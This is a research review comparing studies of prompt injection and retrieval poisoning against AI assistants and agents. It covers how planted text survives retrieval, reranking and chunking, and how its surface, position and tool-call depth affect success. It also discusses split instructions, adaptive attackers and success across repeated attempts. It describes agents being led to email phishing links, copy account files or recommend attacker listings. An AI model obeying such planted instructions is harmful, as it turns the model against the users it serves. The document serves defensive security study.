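One injection tried to make the assistant send emails containing a phishing link. A simpler version of the attack, which copied the user's question into the planted email, got the email retrieved in 56% of cases with GPT-4o as the assistant. The agent often reworded the question before searching, so the copied wording no longer matched well. When the injection was always present, GPT-4o sent the link 77% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 43%, and the measured rate for the whole attack was 38%. For GPT-4o-mini, the retrieval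 rate was 63% and the sending rate 87%, which gives 55%, and the measured rate was 51%. The products agree well with the measured rates, given that there were ten questions and wide variation between runs.

The calculation fails for the other tasks. GPT-4o-mini emailed a phishing link to the user's whole contact list in 44% of runs with the plain injection, but in 84% when Chang and colleagues added both the computed string and the user's question to help retrieval. Retrieval can't explain the difference, because the plain injection reached the model in every run. The added text must have made the model more likely to comply, perhaps by making the email look relevant. On a different task, with several agents working together, similar additions lowered GPT-4o-mini's compliance rate from 54% to 36%. Text added to help retrieval also changes what the model does with the passage, so the two factors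 in the calculation have to be measured with the same planted text.

In the strongest version of the attack, the planted text almost always reached the model, but GPT-4o's compliance ranged from 2% for running planted code to 98% for emailing the contact list. The same code ran in 80% of trials when several GPT-4o agents shared the work. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent running the code treated it as a request from a trusted teammate and never saw the email it came from.

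### When another model reorders the results

In many products, a first search finds candidate passages. A second program, the reranker, then compares each candidate more carefully with the question and picks the few that the answering model will read. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven published attacks in such a system. Earlier papers had mostly evaluated these attacks with the planted text already in the answering model's input, and some had reported success rates around 80%.

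Yin and colleagues tested attacks on product search using Amazon data. The attacker edits the text of one existing listing so that a shopping assistant will recommend it. A retriever (BM25 or an embedding model) picks ten listings, and Qwen3-8B reorders them, reads the top five and recommends three. The main test attacked listings that normally ranked tenth after reranking, too low to be read at the recommending step. The researchers compared a full run, in which the edited listing had to be retrieved again, with a run that kept the set of ten retrieved listings fixed, so that the edit could affect only the later steps.

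The table averages their results over the two retrievers. The third and fourth columns are calculated from their totals.

| Attack | Retrieved (top ten) | Reaches top five, if retrieved | Recommended, if in top five | Recommended overall | Recommended with retrieval frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction to override the task | 59% | 35% | 72% | 15% | 44% |
| CORE-Reason (written by a language model) | 95% | 71% | 79% | 54% | 50% |
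| CORE-Review (written by a language model) | 92% | 66% | 76% | 47% | 55% |
| TAP (written by a language model) | 88% | 49% | 94% | 40% | 57% |
| Three attacks tuned on the model's parameters, averaged | 75% | 5% | 34% | 1% | 2% |

The fixed instruction is hurt most because it adds text unrelated to the product. This weakens the match with the shopper's search, and the listing drops out of the top ten four times in ten. CORE-Reason does slightly better in the full run than in the frozen one because its text tends to repeat the shopper's query, and the retriever ranks such text higher.

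Yin and colleagues conclude that earlier tests substantially overstated the threat. This holds for the fixed instruction and TAP, whose recommendation rates fell by 29 and 17 points, but the average across all seven attacks fell only from 30% to 23%. The three attacks tuned on the model's parameters are weak evidence about retrieval because they had already failed with retrieval frozen, when the reranker put them in the top five only about one time in twenty.

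A reranker that is itself a language model can also help the attacker, because planted text that tells a model to favour a listing can work on the reranker too. With retrieval frozen, adding the reranker raised average attack success by 16.5 points, and then passing five listings to the model instead of ten lowered it by 4.6 points.

Some systems also filter out candidates that contain injections. Yin and colleagues tried three ready-made detectors, and each caught only some of the attacks. The best, Meta's Prompt Guard, reliably detected the fixed instruction but missed nearly all the listings written by a language model. After further training on attacked listings from 104 searches, it caught all seven kinds of attack. But it had trained on those same kinds, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch an attacker who writes differently. When one listing in ten was malicious, about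 29% of the listings the retrained detector flagged were harmless.

The study used one model family and only product titles and descriptions. Real shops can also rank products by sales and ratings, which are harder to fake, and Yin and colleagues note that their figures may be too high for that reason.

### Cutting documents into pieces

Yin and colleagues' system searches whole listings. Many other systems cut each document into chunks and search those. Chunking can separate the part of a planted text that matches the question from the part that carries the false answer. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, tested knowledge poisoning with chunking and a reranker in place. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 88% to 13%. The success rates of two other published attacks fell from 90% to 15% and from 94% to 32%.

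The remaining rate of 13 to 17% could be largely coincidence, because at least 13 of Dahal and Xiong's 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's target without any attack. However, the two papers differ in their models and probably in their target answers.

Nie and colleagues measured how much of a planted document's similarity to the question is kept by its best chunk. With chunks of 128 characters, PoisonedRAG's documents kept about a third. With 512 characters they kept about 70%, roughly what a chunk needs to get past the reranker. A 128-character chunk holds around twenty words, fewer than the false evidence in a PoisonedRAG passage, so chunks of that size were bound to split the passages. Longer chunks will probably give operators less protection.

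The protection also depends on the attacker not expecting it. Nie and colleagues built an attack that accounts for both chunking and reranking, and it succeeded 92% of the time in the same system. In their main setting, the attacker can practise on a reranker of the same general type as the target's. In a weaker variant they describe, the attacker can't see a reranker's internals but still needs to see its scores.

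### Near-certain retrieval and poor survival

Chang and colleagues report that planted text almost always reaches the model, while Yin and colleagues report that much of it doesn't. The attackers in the two tests start with different kinds of text. In Chang and colleagues' test, the injection is unrelated to the question and would never be retrieved on its own, so the attacker adds a string built for that question and that embedding model. In Yin and colleagues' test, the listing is already relevant enough to be a candidate, and the attacker edits it mostly to influence the model that writes the recommendations. Some of these edits make the listing less relevant.

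The two studies broadly agree about the first search, which is where they overlap. Text written for that search gets through it, as CORE-Reason did 95% of the time, but other text often doesn't. Chang and colleagues' attack is easier from there, because the top five results go straight to the model. They say they did not test it against a reranker or against search that combines keywords with embeddings.

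There is reason to think a reranker would weaken Chang and colleagues' attack. When Nie and colleagues tuned their attack for the first search alone, success fell from 92% to 14%, and the attacks that Yin and colleagues' reranker demoted were also strings of machine-chosen tokens. But Yin and colleagues' reranker obeyed plain instructions fairly readily. With retrieval frozen, it moved the fixed override instruction into the top five 69% of the time, and Chang and colleagues' planted text also contains an instruction. A reranker that only scores relevance would probably stop more of this text than a general language model used as a reranker. Keyword search might help too, since a computed string need not share any words with the question, but an attacker can add those words, and Sung and colleagues' results show that only a few are needed.

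## Does it matter where the planted text appears?

The rerankers in the last experiments selected the passages the model would read and set their order. Most of the earlier tests left that order to the retriever and never varied it. Researchers use the place of planted text to mean several things, including order, and an attacker controls some of them much better than others.

| Meaning of place | Example | Who mostly decides it |
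|---|---|---|
| Rank among the retrieved passages | Third of five | The retriever and any reranker |
| Position inside one document | The last line of an email | The attacker |
| Kind of surface | A README file or a chat message | The attacker, within the limits of their access |
| Step in a sequence of tool calls | The output of the second tool that the agent calls | The agent, following the user's task |

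### Rank among the retrieved passages

In *Lost in the Middle* (2024), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that language models made the least use of a document in the middle of a long context and more use of one near the beginning or the end. The documents were not malicious, but a model might overlook a planted passage in the middle just as it can overlook one containing the right answer.

Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, tested this with Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack. GRADA is a defence that reorders retrieved passages by how much they resemble one another, so a passage written to match the question but unlike the other passages drops down the list. In an appendix, the researchers studied attacks with one poisoned passage, which normally ranked first because PoisonedRAG passages open with a copy of the target question. They tested the passage in first place and in the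 middle, each with and without the copied question.

| Poisoned passage | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the question, usual place | 59% | 56% | 48% | 54.3% |
| With the question, in the middle | 59% | 54% | 37% | 50.0% |
| Without the question, usual place | 66% | 61% | 51% | 59.3% |
| Without the question, in the middle | 63% | 51% | 34% | 49.3% |

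Zheng and colleagues report a 10% drop when the planted passage is in the middle of the context, which matches the result for passages without the copied question. But an attacker needs that question to get the passage retrieved, and with it included the average drop was only 4.3 points. Almost all of that drop came from MS MARCO. On HotpotQA the passage did exactly as well in the middle, and on Natural Questions the difference was two points.

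These figures can't show whether the middle is a bad position or the first a good one, because the comparison doesn't include last place. In another of their tests, the reranker received only as many passages as the model would read, so it could change their order but not remove any. Attack success on MS MARCO with GPT-3.5 Turbo still fell by 17%. The reranker tends to send isolated passages to the bottom, so the poisoned one had probably moved towards the end. If so, this suggests that the attack became less successful because the passage lost first place, which is not quite the effect that Liu and colleagues described.

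Zhurekbay and colleagues tested their DenialRAG passage at each of five ranks, alongside four clean passages from Natural Questions. The attack succeeded 93% to 95% of the time on Mistral 7B and 89% to 93% on Llama 3.1 8B, with no trend from first rank to last. In their separate test of k, the number of retrieved passages, the same setting gave 89% on Mistral and 88% on Llama, so repeating the attack changed the success rate about as much as moving the passage did.

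The two papers disagree less than it seems. The only question set they share is Natural Questions, where Zheng and colleagues' passage lost two points if it kept the copied question. Zhurekbay and colleagues didn't run their position test on MS MARCO, where the large fall occurred. The attacks also differ. A DenialRAG passage names the correct answer and argues against it, so its position relative to the competing passages may matter less. A bare assertion has no such argument, and its success rate started near 50%, which leaves more questions on which a small change could change the answer. Neither test is very informative about long contexts, where being in the middle should matter most.

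### One instruction on 36 surfaces

An agent can read text from files, messages and web pages. Guo and colleagues tested whether the kind of source matters by planting the same instruction in one kind at a time.

They built 30 long tasks in three groups. The ten coding tasks each combine two to five exercises from an existing benchmark and cover 19 surfaces, including the project's README (its introductory notes), its TODO list, program files and data files. The ten tool-use tasks combine requests from AgentDojo and cover 13 surfaces, such as web pages, reviews, emails and calendar entries. The ten workflow tasks use GitHub (code hosting), Slack (chat), Confluence (a team wiki) and Jira (issue tracking). The attacker has 24 goals across the three groups, and scripts check whether the agent carried them out. The rates below are conditional ASRs, which count only runs where the agent read the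 planted text.

The clearest differences are in coding. The table shows OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the last two columns are averages calculated from the published rates.

| Where the instruction stood | List all files | Write an insecure database query | Copy the system's account file | Other four goals | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| README | 86% | 79% | 17% | 0% | 26% |
| TODO list | 61% | 59% | 0% | 1% | 18% |
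| Program file | 19% | 11% | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% | 5% | 2% | 10% |
| End of the user's own request | 100% | 100% | 100% | 58% | 76% |
| Description of a tool | 100% | 97% | 100% | 68% | 81% |

On average, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction 2.6 times as often when it was planted in a documentation file (README or TODO) as when it was planted in a program or data file. Guo and colleagues call this the trust region effect. The name describes only behaviour, and they say they did not measure anything inside the model that corresponds to trust.

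Two goals, listing files and adding a database function, account for nearly all of the gap. A project's notes might plausibly ask for either, which may be why the README made such a difference. Over the other five goals, GPT-5.4 followed instructions planted in documentation files about 2% of the time and those in program and data files about 3%. For one of these, writing a scholarship program that favours some minority groups, program files worked better than documentation (10% against 0% and 4%).

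The user's wording may also have helped the attacker. Every combined coding task opens with a note telling the agent to look around the project first and skim any documentation for context. That gives the documentation some authority, and the gap might be smaller for an agent that gets no such note.

Outsiders cannot normally write to the places in the last two rows, which Guo and colleagues include only for comparison. These rows show that GPT-5.4 treats its sources differently, as vendors intend. But in Damianakis and Psounis's authority ranking, instructions in a README have no more authority than instructions in a data file.

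The same effect is less sharp in the other two groups. In the workflow tasks, GPT-5.4 followed the instruction in 23% of runs when a phishing notice was planted in a GitHub comment, the most successful combination, and never when it was in Jira. In the tool-use tasks, where the reported agent ran on the older GPT-4o, text planted in web pages and reviews succeeded most often, at 55 to 64% depending on the attacker's goals. Text planted in emails, the route EchoLeak used, succeeded 19 to 36% of the time.

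### Ignored instructions and unread files

In most failures, the model ignored the planted instruction. When GPT-4o read the instruction in a tool-use task and the attack failed, it had ignored the instruction in 81.3% of cases, tried and failed to carry it out in 18.0%, and refused in 0.7%. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% of failures and refused in 33.2%. A refusal can alert the user to the planted text, but an agent that ignores the text without mentioning it leaves it in place for the next reader.

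The agents differed from one another even more than the surfaces did.

| Agent | Tool use | Workflow | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 65.3% | 67.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.2% | 6.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

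Placement can make little difference when an agent almost never obeys the planted instruction wherever it appears, as with GPT-5.6 and the two Claude models. But these low rates apply to one fixed wording. Guo and colleagues also trained a small model to write injections, using only GPT-4o as the target, and then tested it on GPT-5.4 in 30 new situations. Its injections succeeded in a third of the situations, while three standard templates placed in the same spots never succeeded.

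A conditional rate, meaning how often a model obeys planted text it has read, can mislead when the model rarely reads the file. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and TODO files in under 5% of its runs, although the task told it to look at the documentation, and it opened program and data files in 77 to 88%. It often obeyed the documentation when it read it, but so few runs got that far that the rate is unstable. An attacker who used only the conditional figures would pick the README and fail at least 95% of the time. If Gemini obeyed program files at its average coding rate of 67%, an instruction planted there would succeed in about half of all runs.

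### Start, middle or end of a document

Guo and colleagues also varied where the instruction appeared in the document for each surface. The coding and workflow rates are for GPT-5.4, and the tool-use rates are for GPT-4o.

| Position of the instruction | Tool use | Coding | Workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.5% | 12.6% | 2.3% |
| Middle | 40.1% | 11.1% | 3.3% |
| End | 51.2% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

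Planted text worked best at the end in all three groups, beating the start by 11.7 points in tool use but by only 0.4 points in coding. Guo and colleagues suggest a recency effect, in which the text nearest the agent's next action influences it most. The large gap comes from GPT-4o alone, so it may be due to older models or to the tool-use tasks, and the table isn't enough to tell which.

Position affects false evidence differently. A DenialRAG passage normally asserts the false answer, works in details from the question, denies the correct answer and then reaffirms the false one. When Zhurekbay and colleagues moved the denial to the last sentence, average success over four models fell from 79.0% to 65.0% on Natural Questions, from 76.8% to 67.8% on HotpotQA and from 70.2% to 57.2% on MS MARCO. The average drop of 12 points is about 70% of the loss from deleting the denial. They think a late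 denial gives the model more opportunity to recover the correct answer first. The move also makes the passage end on the correct answer instead of the false one, which could also lower success. The order of the sentences within this passage mattered much more than the passage's rank among five.

A defence can change which position works best for the attacker. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) studies planted text that tries to get an assistant to save a false memory. One test put the text before a document, after it, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The assistant's defence marked untrusted text so that the model could tell it apart from instructions, and the researchers had adapted the attack to that defence. With Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, text placed before the document succeeded 0% of the time on one set of documents and 6% on another. Text inside the document succeeded much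 more often, especially towards the beginning or middle. GPT-5.5 was harder to attack overall, and position made only a modest difference.

These results don't directly contradict the end-placement result, since Guo and colleagues used a fixed wording with no such defence. But they make it unsafe for an operator to assume that treating the last lines of each document with extra suspicion will protect an agent.

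### Early or late in a sequence of tool calls

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested whether it matters which tool returns the planted text. A ReAct agent repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. Rashidi wrote 20 scenarios, each with a user request and a chain of three tools that would fulfil it, and planted an instruction in the output of one tool. The 460 trials used two small models, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 runs per column.

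| Planted text in the output of tool number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent got that far | 18 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Runs in which it obeyed | 12 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack success rate | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditional ASR | 67% | 57% | 29% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the fall from the first tool to the second happened because the agent stopped early. For example, when asked what meetings the user had that week, it called the calendar, answered, and never opened the contact list that contained the instruction. The zeros at the end have a similar cause, since no scenario needs a fourth or fifth tool and the agent reached those positions only when it made extra calls. Letting it take up to seven turns instead of five made almost no difference.

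Rashidi argues that depth also protects the agent by lowering the conditional ASR. He suggests that after two ordinary tool results the agent has a settled idea of its task and is more likely to treat the planted instruction as noise. The evidence is thin. The difference between 12 successes in 18 runs and two in seven could be due to chance, and one of the two successes at the third tool occurred because the agent called that tool first. Rashidi also used the number of tools the agent called to infer whether it had read the planted text, whereas Guo and colleagues checked that the planted words were in the retrieved content.

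Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed the planted instruction at any depth, but this was partly because it sometimes didn't do the task. When the instruction was in the first tool's output, the model called no tools in nine of 20 runs and at least one tool in the other 11.

Guo and colleagues tested reading order more directly. They took one workflow task with four surfaces and wrote a version of the request for each of the 24 possible orders of reading them. With five attacker goals and three positions on each surface, this came to 1,440 runs on GPT-5.4.

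| | Read first | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional ASR | 6.8% | 3.5% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| 95% interval | 4.4–10.4% | 1.9–6.2% | 3.4–8.7% | 3.0–7.9% |

The intervals overlap and there is no steady decline. Guo and colleagues conclude that the surface matters more than the order. In these runs, though, the surfaces hardly differed either. Rates ranged from 6.9% for Slack to 1.4% for Jira, with intervals that only just overlap. When an attack rarely works anywhere, a moderate effect of order would be hard to detect.

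The two studies mostly measure different things. Rashidi's drop from 60% to 0% includes runs in which the agent never reached the planted text, and his agent often finished before reaching it. Guo and colleagues told the agent to read all four surfaces and counted only the runs in which it read the instruction, which removes most of what caused Rashidi's drop. Both results are consistent with an agent that is less likely to read an instruction placed later, but about equally likely to obey any instruction it reads. They would conflict only if the fall in Rashidi's success rate among runs in which the agent read the text held up in a larger sample.

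Recency could explain why placing an instruction at the end of a document helps the attacker while placing it at a later step does not. The agent chooses its next action after every tool result, so an instruction at the end of the latest result is the last thing it reads before acting, whether at the first step or the fourth.

The length of the whole task made a clearer difference. In coding tasks with a single exercise, GPT-5.4's conditional ASR averaged 23.8%, compared with 12.2% with two or three exercises and 10.7% with four or five. A longer task gives the agent both more legitimate text and more work, and the experiment doesn't show which of these lowered the ASR.

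Rashidi proposes cleaning only the first tool's output, which accounted for 12 of the 18 successes and would take less work than checking every result. An attacker who knew about this would target the second tool's output instead. In the scenarios that involved reading files, three of four attacks succeeded there, and Rashidi recommends checking at least two results for such tasks.

### Can the attacker choose the place?

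An attacker has almost no control over rank, and the step in a sequence depends on what the user asks for. That leaves the surface and the position within it as the choices worth making, and they can matter a great deal. Guo and colleagues compared a surface picked at random with the one that had worked best in earlier tests, using the standard wording and always placing the planted text at the end. Against GPT-4o, the better surface raised the attack's success rate from 25.6% to 34.7% for new attacker goals, and from 38.8% to 77.1% for new user tasks.

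Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, when prompted to choose where to plant the text for each task, generally did no better than a simple rule. The rule ranks kinds of surface by their average success on past tasks and tries the end of each surface first, then the middle, then the start. Both methods had a limited number of attempts, with fixed wording and no feedback between attempts. With one attempt in the tool-use tasks, the rule succeeded 53% of the time and GPT-5.4 succeeded 42% of the time. GPT-5.4 did better in the workflow tasks for some numbers of attempts, and the two were about equal in coding.

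An attacker trained to choose both the place and the wording did about as well as one that had learned only the wording and used the rule for placement, but didn't clearly beat it. In eight comparisons, the attacker using the rule won five, lost two and tied one. When that attacker had to pick its own places, it did worse in every comparison, by 25 points in some.

The rule depends on a record of past successes against a similar agent, which an outsider may not have. A ranking made for one agent may also be wrong for another. GPT-4o was most susceptible to text planted in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more susceptible to shared documents and calendar entries. Many attackers can write on only one kind of surface. Someone who can only send email can choose only where in the message to put the instruction, and email ranked last of seven surfaces for GPT-4o.

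## What changes when an agent reads many sources?

In most experiments so far, researchers fixed k, the number of retrieved passages, before the test began. An agent with a search tool has no fixed k. After each result, it can search again in different words, open a full document, or stop and answer. Nobody knows how much it will read, and therefore what share of the context the attacker will control, until the run is over.

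Suppose an agent's first search returns ten passages, one of them planted. If the agent answers immediately, the attacker wrote 10% of what it read. If a second search brings ten new, clean passages, the share falls to 5%. But a second search on the same subject may well return the planted passage again, and an agent that opens the planted document in full could read more of the attacker's text than of anyone else's. A planted page can also send the agent to another page the attacker owns, as in the demonstration against Devin.

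Reading more sources lowers the attacker's share of the input but makes the agent more likely to meet planted text at all. If 1% of the pages on a subject carry planted text and an agent picks pages at random, it has about a 5% chance of meeting at least one such page when it reads five pages and about a 40% chance when it reads fifty.

An attacker might also control several of the sources an agent reads. Rashidi estimated what an attacker would gain by planting text in every tool output of his 20 scenarios instead of one. With the most effective wording, success would rise from the 60% he measured for the first tool to 75%. He assumes the attack would still fail in the five scenarios that had resisted every wording at every depth. He calculated the figure from runs with one planted output each, so it leaves out any effect of repetition, which might lead a model to follow an instruction it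 would ignore after a single reading.

### One planted passage in four designs

Korn ran the earlier single-passage test on four systems, all built on GPT-5-mini. As before, the standard system reads ten passages once, and the recursive system writes code to search about 2,600. The agentic system can repeatedly use two tools, one that returns ten passages per search and one that opens a chosen document. The multi-agent system, Korn's version of a published design called MADAM-RAG, gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model, lets the copies debate, and has another copy write the answer.

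| System | CorruptRAG success | Ordinary false passage, success once retrieved | Wrong answers under CorruptRAG | Median time per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.9% | 49.3% | 72.6% | 6 seconds |
| Agentic | 43.8% | 14.9% | 29.3% | 11 seconds |
| Multi-agent | 45.5% | 44.7% | 1.5% | 337 seconds |
| Recursive | 24.4% | 16.1% | 29.2% | 80 seconds |

The two success columns cover only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, while wrong answers are given as a share of all 921 questions.

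The multi-agent row looks contradictory because Korn's success count evidently includes answers that offer both candidates without choosing. The multi-agent system constantly gave such answers, so it rarely committed to a wrong one. Even without an attack, it failed to settle on an answer for 41.4% of questions, which Korn thinks may partly reflect differences from the original design.

Counting only wrong answers also removes the gap between the agentic and recursive systems, which were both wrong on 29% of questions under attack. Without an attack, the recursive system was already wrong on 6.8% of questions and the agentic one on 2.3%, so the attack still did somewhat more damage to the agentic system. But most of the gap in the success column comes from hedging.

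The CorruptRAG passage reached all four systems for practically every question, so delivery doesn't explain the differences. Korn suggests that the agentic system looks for corroboration and in effect takes a majority vote among sources. In one example, the standard system named the wrong chief executive of Wipro, while the agentic system reported that one document disagreed with several others and sided with the majority. This worked much better against an ordinary false passage than against CorruptRAG, which includes a claim that the other sources are out of date, so a majority vote is little help to a model that accepts it.

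Korn also found that 63% of the agentic system's wrong answers repeated the attack's typical phrases, compared with 34% for the standard system. Korn argues that repeated searching gives the persuasive wording more chances to work, but the agentic system also narrates its search, so it would probably quote its sources more anyway.

The recursive system's resistance could come from the extra text, which dilutes the planted passage, or from the way its code compares passages. Zhurekbay and colleagues found that nineteen extra clean passages barely weakened DenialRAG, which is some evidence against dilution, although twenty passages are far fewer than 2,600 and their models were small. Korn points out that the recursive system's context contained the ordinary false passage for about 94.5% of questions, far more often than the standard system's did, yet the attack succeeded less often. A direct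 test would give a standard system the same text, but about 90% of these contexts are too long for GPT-5-mini to read at once.

The comparison covers one model and one set of factual questions. Korn did not establish which documents each system consulted, so the attacker's final share in the agentic runs is unknown. Korn regards the rates as lower bounds because the attacker did not adapt the passage to any of the designs.

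### One source among a hundred

When an agent reads more honest sources, their true claims can outweigh a false one. The extra sources may not counter a planted instruction, because they often contain no instructions that compete with it. For example, ninety-nine honest product reviews would not tell the agent to do anything different.

In *ObliInjection*, Wang and colleagues trained the planted text to work in any segment order, because the attacker controls one segment and can't predict where it will appear. The goal was to make the model print a fixed sentence, such as a statement that the product is useless, instead of doing its task. The table shows averages over seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and random segment orders.

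| Task | Segments | Attacker's share | Attack trained for any order | Strongest earlier attack | Handwritten injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise product reviews | 100 | 1% | 99.0% | 56.8% | 5.9% |
| Summarise news articles | 6 | 17% | 98.7% | 40.1% | 22.2% |
| Answer questions from passages | 10 | 10% | 99.6% | 48.5% | 26.9% |

The trained attack worked equally well whether the attacker controlled 1% of the segments or 17%. A version trained on a single fixed order still succeeded 85 to 91% of the time, so not knowing the order was only a modest obstacle. The handwritten injection did worst on the task with a hundred reviews, but the three tasks differ in too many ways to attribute that to the number of segments.

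These attackers had the parameters of the models they attacked, and the models were small and weak. When the attackers had no access to GPT-4o, the attack succeeded against it 24.0% of the time. After about 120,000 queries that returned the model's word probabilities, success rose to 95.2%, and the resulting text also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash 87.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained a keyword such as "useless". No test required an agent to take an action.

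Another defence drops one segment at random, has the model answer from the rest, repeats this 50 times and takes the majority answer. The attack still succeeded 99.3% of the time on the reviews. Dropping one of a hundred reviews removes the planted one only 1% of the time, so nearly every answer in the vote came from a context that contained it.

### An instruction that no source contains

An attacker who controls two sources can split an instruction between them instead of repeating it in both. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would act on an instruction that no single text states in full. Earlier split-knowledge poisoning attacks mostly failed in tests, but they relied on a legitimate passage to supply the missing part. In *Divide and Inject*, the attacker writes all the pieces and the agent has to combine them.

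Lee and colleagues tested seven models on email, GitHub and Slack tasks, with 81 combinations of user task and attacker goal per model. The split instruction succeeded in 61.4% of combinations on average, compared with 32.8% for a complete instruction refined in the same way. When they placed the pieces in separate tool outputs, success was 40.7% or 47.6%, depending on how much other text the outputs contained. With the longer outputs, success was 96.3% on Ministral 3 14B, 77.8% on GPT-5.1 and zero on GPT-5.6 Luna.

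In further tests on four of the models, Lee and colleagues removed pieces from attacks that had worked. When only one piece remained, the attack succeeded between 0 and 29.3% of the time, depending on the model and the setting. Some pieces therefore revealed more of the goal than intended, but most of these attacks needed a combination of pieces.

The attacker in these tests could refine an attack by running the target agent up to 129 times per goal, stopping at the first success. The rates therefore apply to a persistent attacker with a copy of the agent to practise on. Without this refinement, split instructions succeeded only 5.1% of the time.

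Split attacks make the number of poisoned sources harder to define. Each source might look harmless by itself, so a reviewer could find no malicious sources to count. It is more useful to count the sources the attacker can write in, whatever those sources seem to contain.

Reading many sources also weakens any defence that checks each source separately. Chang and colleagues note that such checks may miss an attack whose meaning appears only when sources are combined, and that detecting it may require linking information across sources and successive interactions. Separate checks can also miss complete instructions. In Wang and colleagues' tests, two detectors that inspected each segment missed 79.6% and 92.6% of the planted instructions. A rule that limits what any untrusted text can cause the agent to do has an advantage because it doesn't have to recognise the instruction.

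### One planted text, many runs

An attacker can plant a single web page or shared document that reaches thousands of users. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the same text can work across many of those users' tasks. They trained each planted segment on ten tasks, and it succeeded on average 96 to 98% of the time on the other ninety.

The expected number of victims is the number of runs multiplied by the success rate. If 10,000 runs read a page whose text works 0.1% of the time, the attacker can expect ten victims. That average doesn't depend on whether the runs are independent, but the risk of at least one success does. If they are independent, the formula used earlier for several poisoned passages, $1 - (1 - p)^m$ with m now counting runs, gives a risk of practically 100%. If instead the text has a 0.1% chance of working against this product at all, and then works every time, there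 is a 0.1% chance of 10,000 victims and otherwise there are none.

### Success rates by number of attempts

The same formula applies to an attacker who tries repeatedly. Some system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, include data for checking it. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents after the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for known attacks, and Google published no injection results in the documents compared.

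The newest card with comparable figures is for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026. According to the card's results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% on the same test, and that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, though the true rate could still be about 2%. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November (Anthropic, *Announcements*).

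Older cards cover longer series of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but that when the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The table compares such results with the formula. Its last three rows come from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), which tested browser agents on 1,024 tasks against an attacker who revised the text after each failure.

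| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, revised attacks | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5, revised attacks | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |
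| Kimi K2, revised attacks | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95.4% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 but far too high for a hundred, probably because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest. An attacker would then succeed 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 63% with a hundred, and 34.0% with ten, close to the measured 33.6%. This is a fit to only three numbers, and a wide spread of vulnerabilities would probably fit them as well. Testing more than a hundred attempts could help distinguish the two, because the success rate would stop rising if the remaining scenarios are immune but keep rising slowly if they are only harder.

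Against GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, the formula instead underestimates the attacker's success, because the first attempt used a fixed text that almost never worked and later attempts used what the failures had revealed. A one-attempt success rate is therefore a poor predictor for an attacker who gets feedback. Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Revised attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded 40.6% of the time when they only had to change the agent's answer, but 7.9% when they had to make it change something in an application.

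Researchers have begun to include the number of attempts in how they measure attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) reports success in each scenario as a function of the number of attempts allowed. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports the share of scenarios that resist a given number of adaptive attempts, with up to 320 attempts per scenario.

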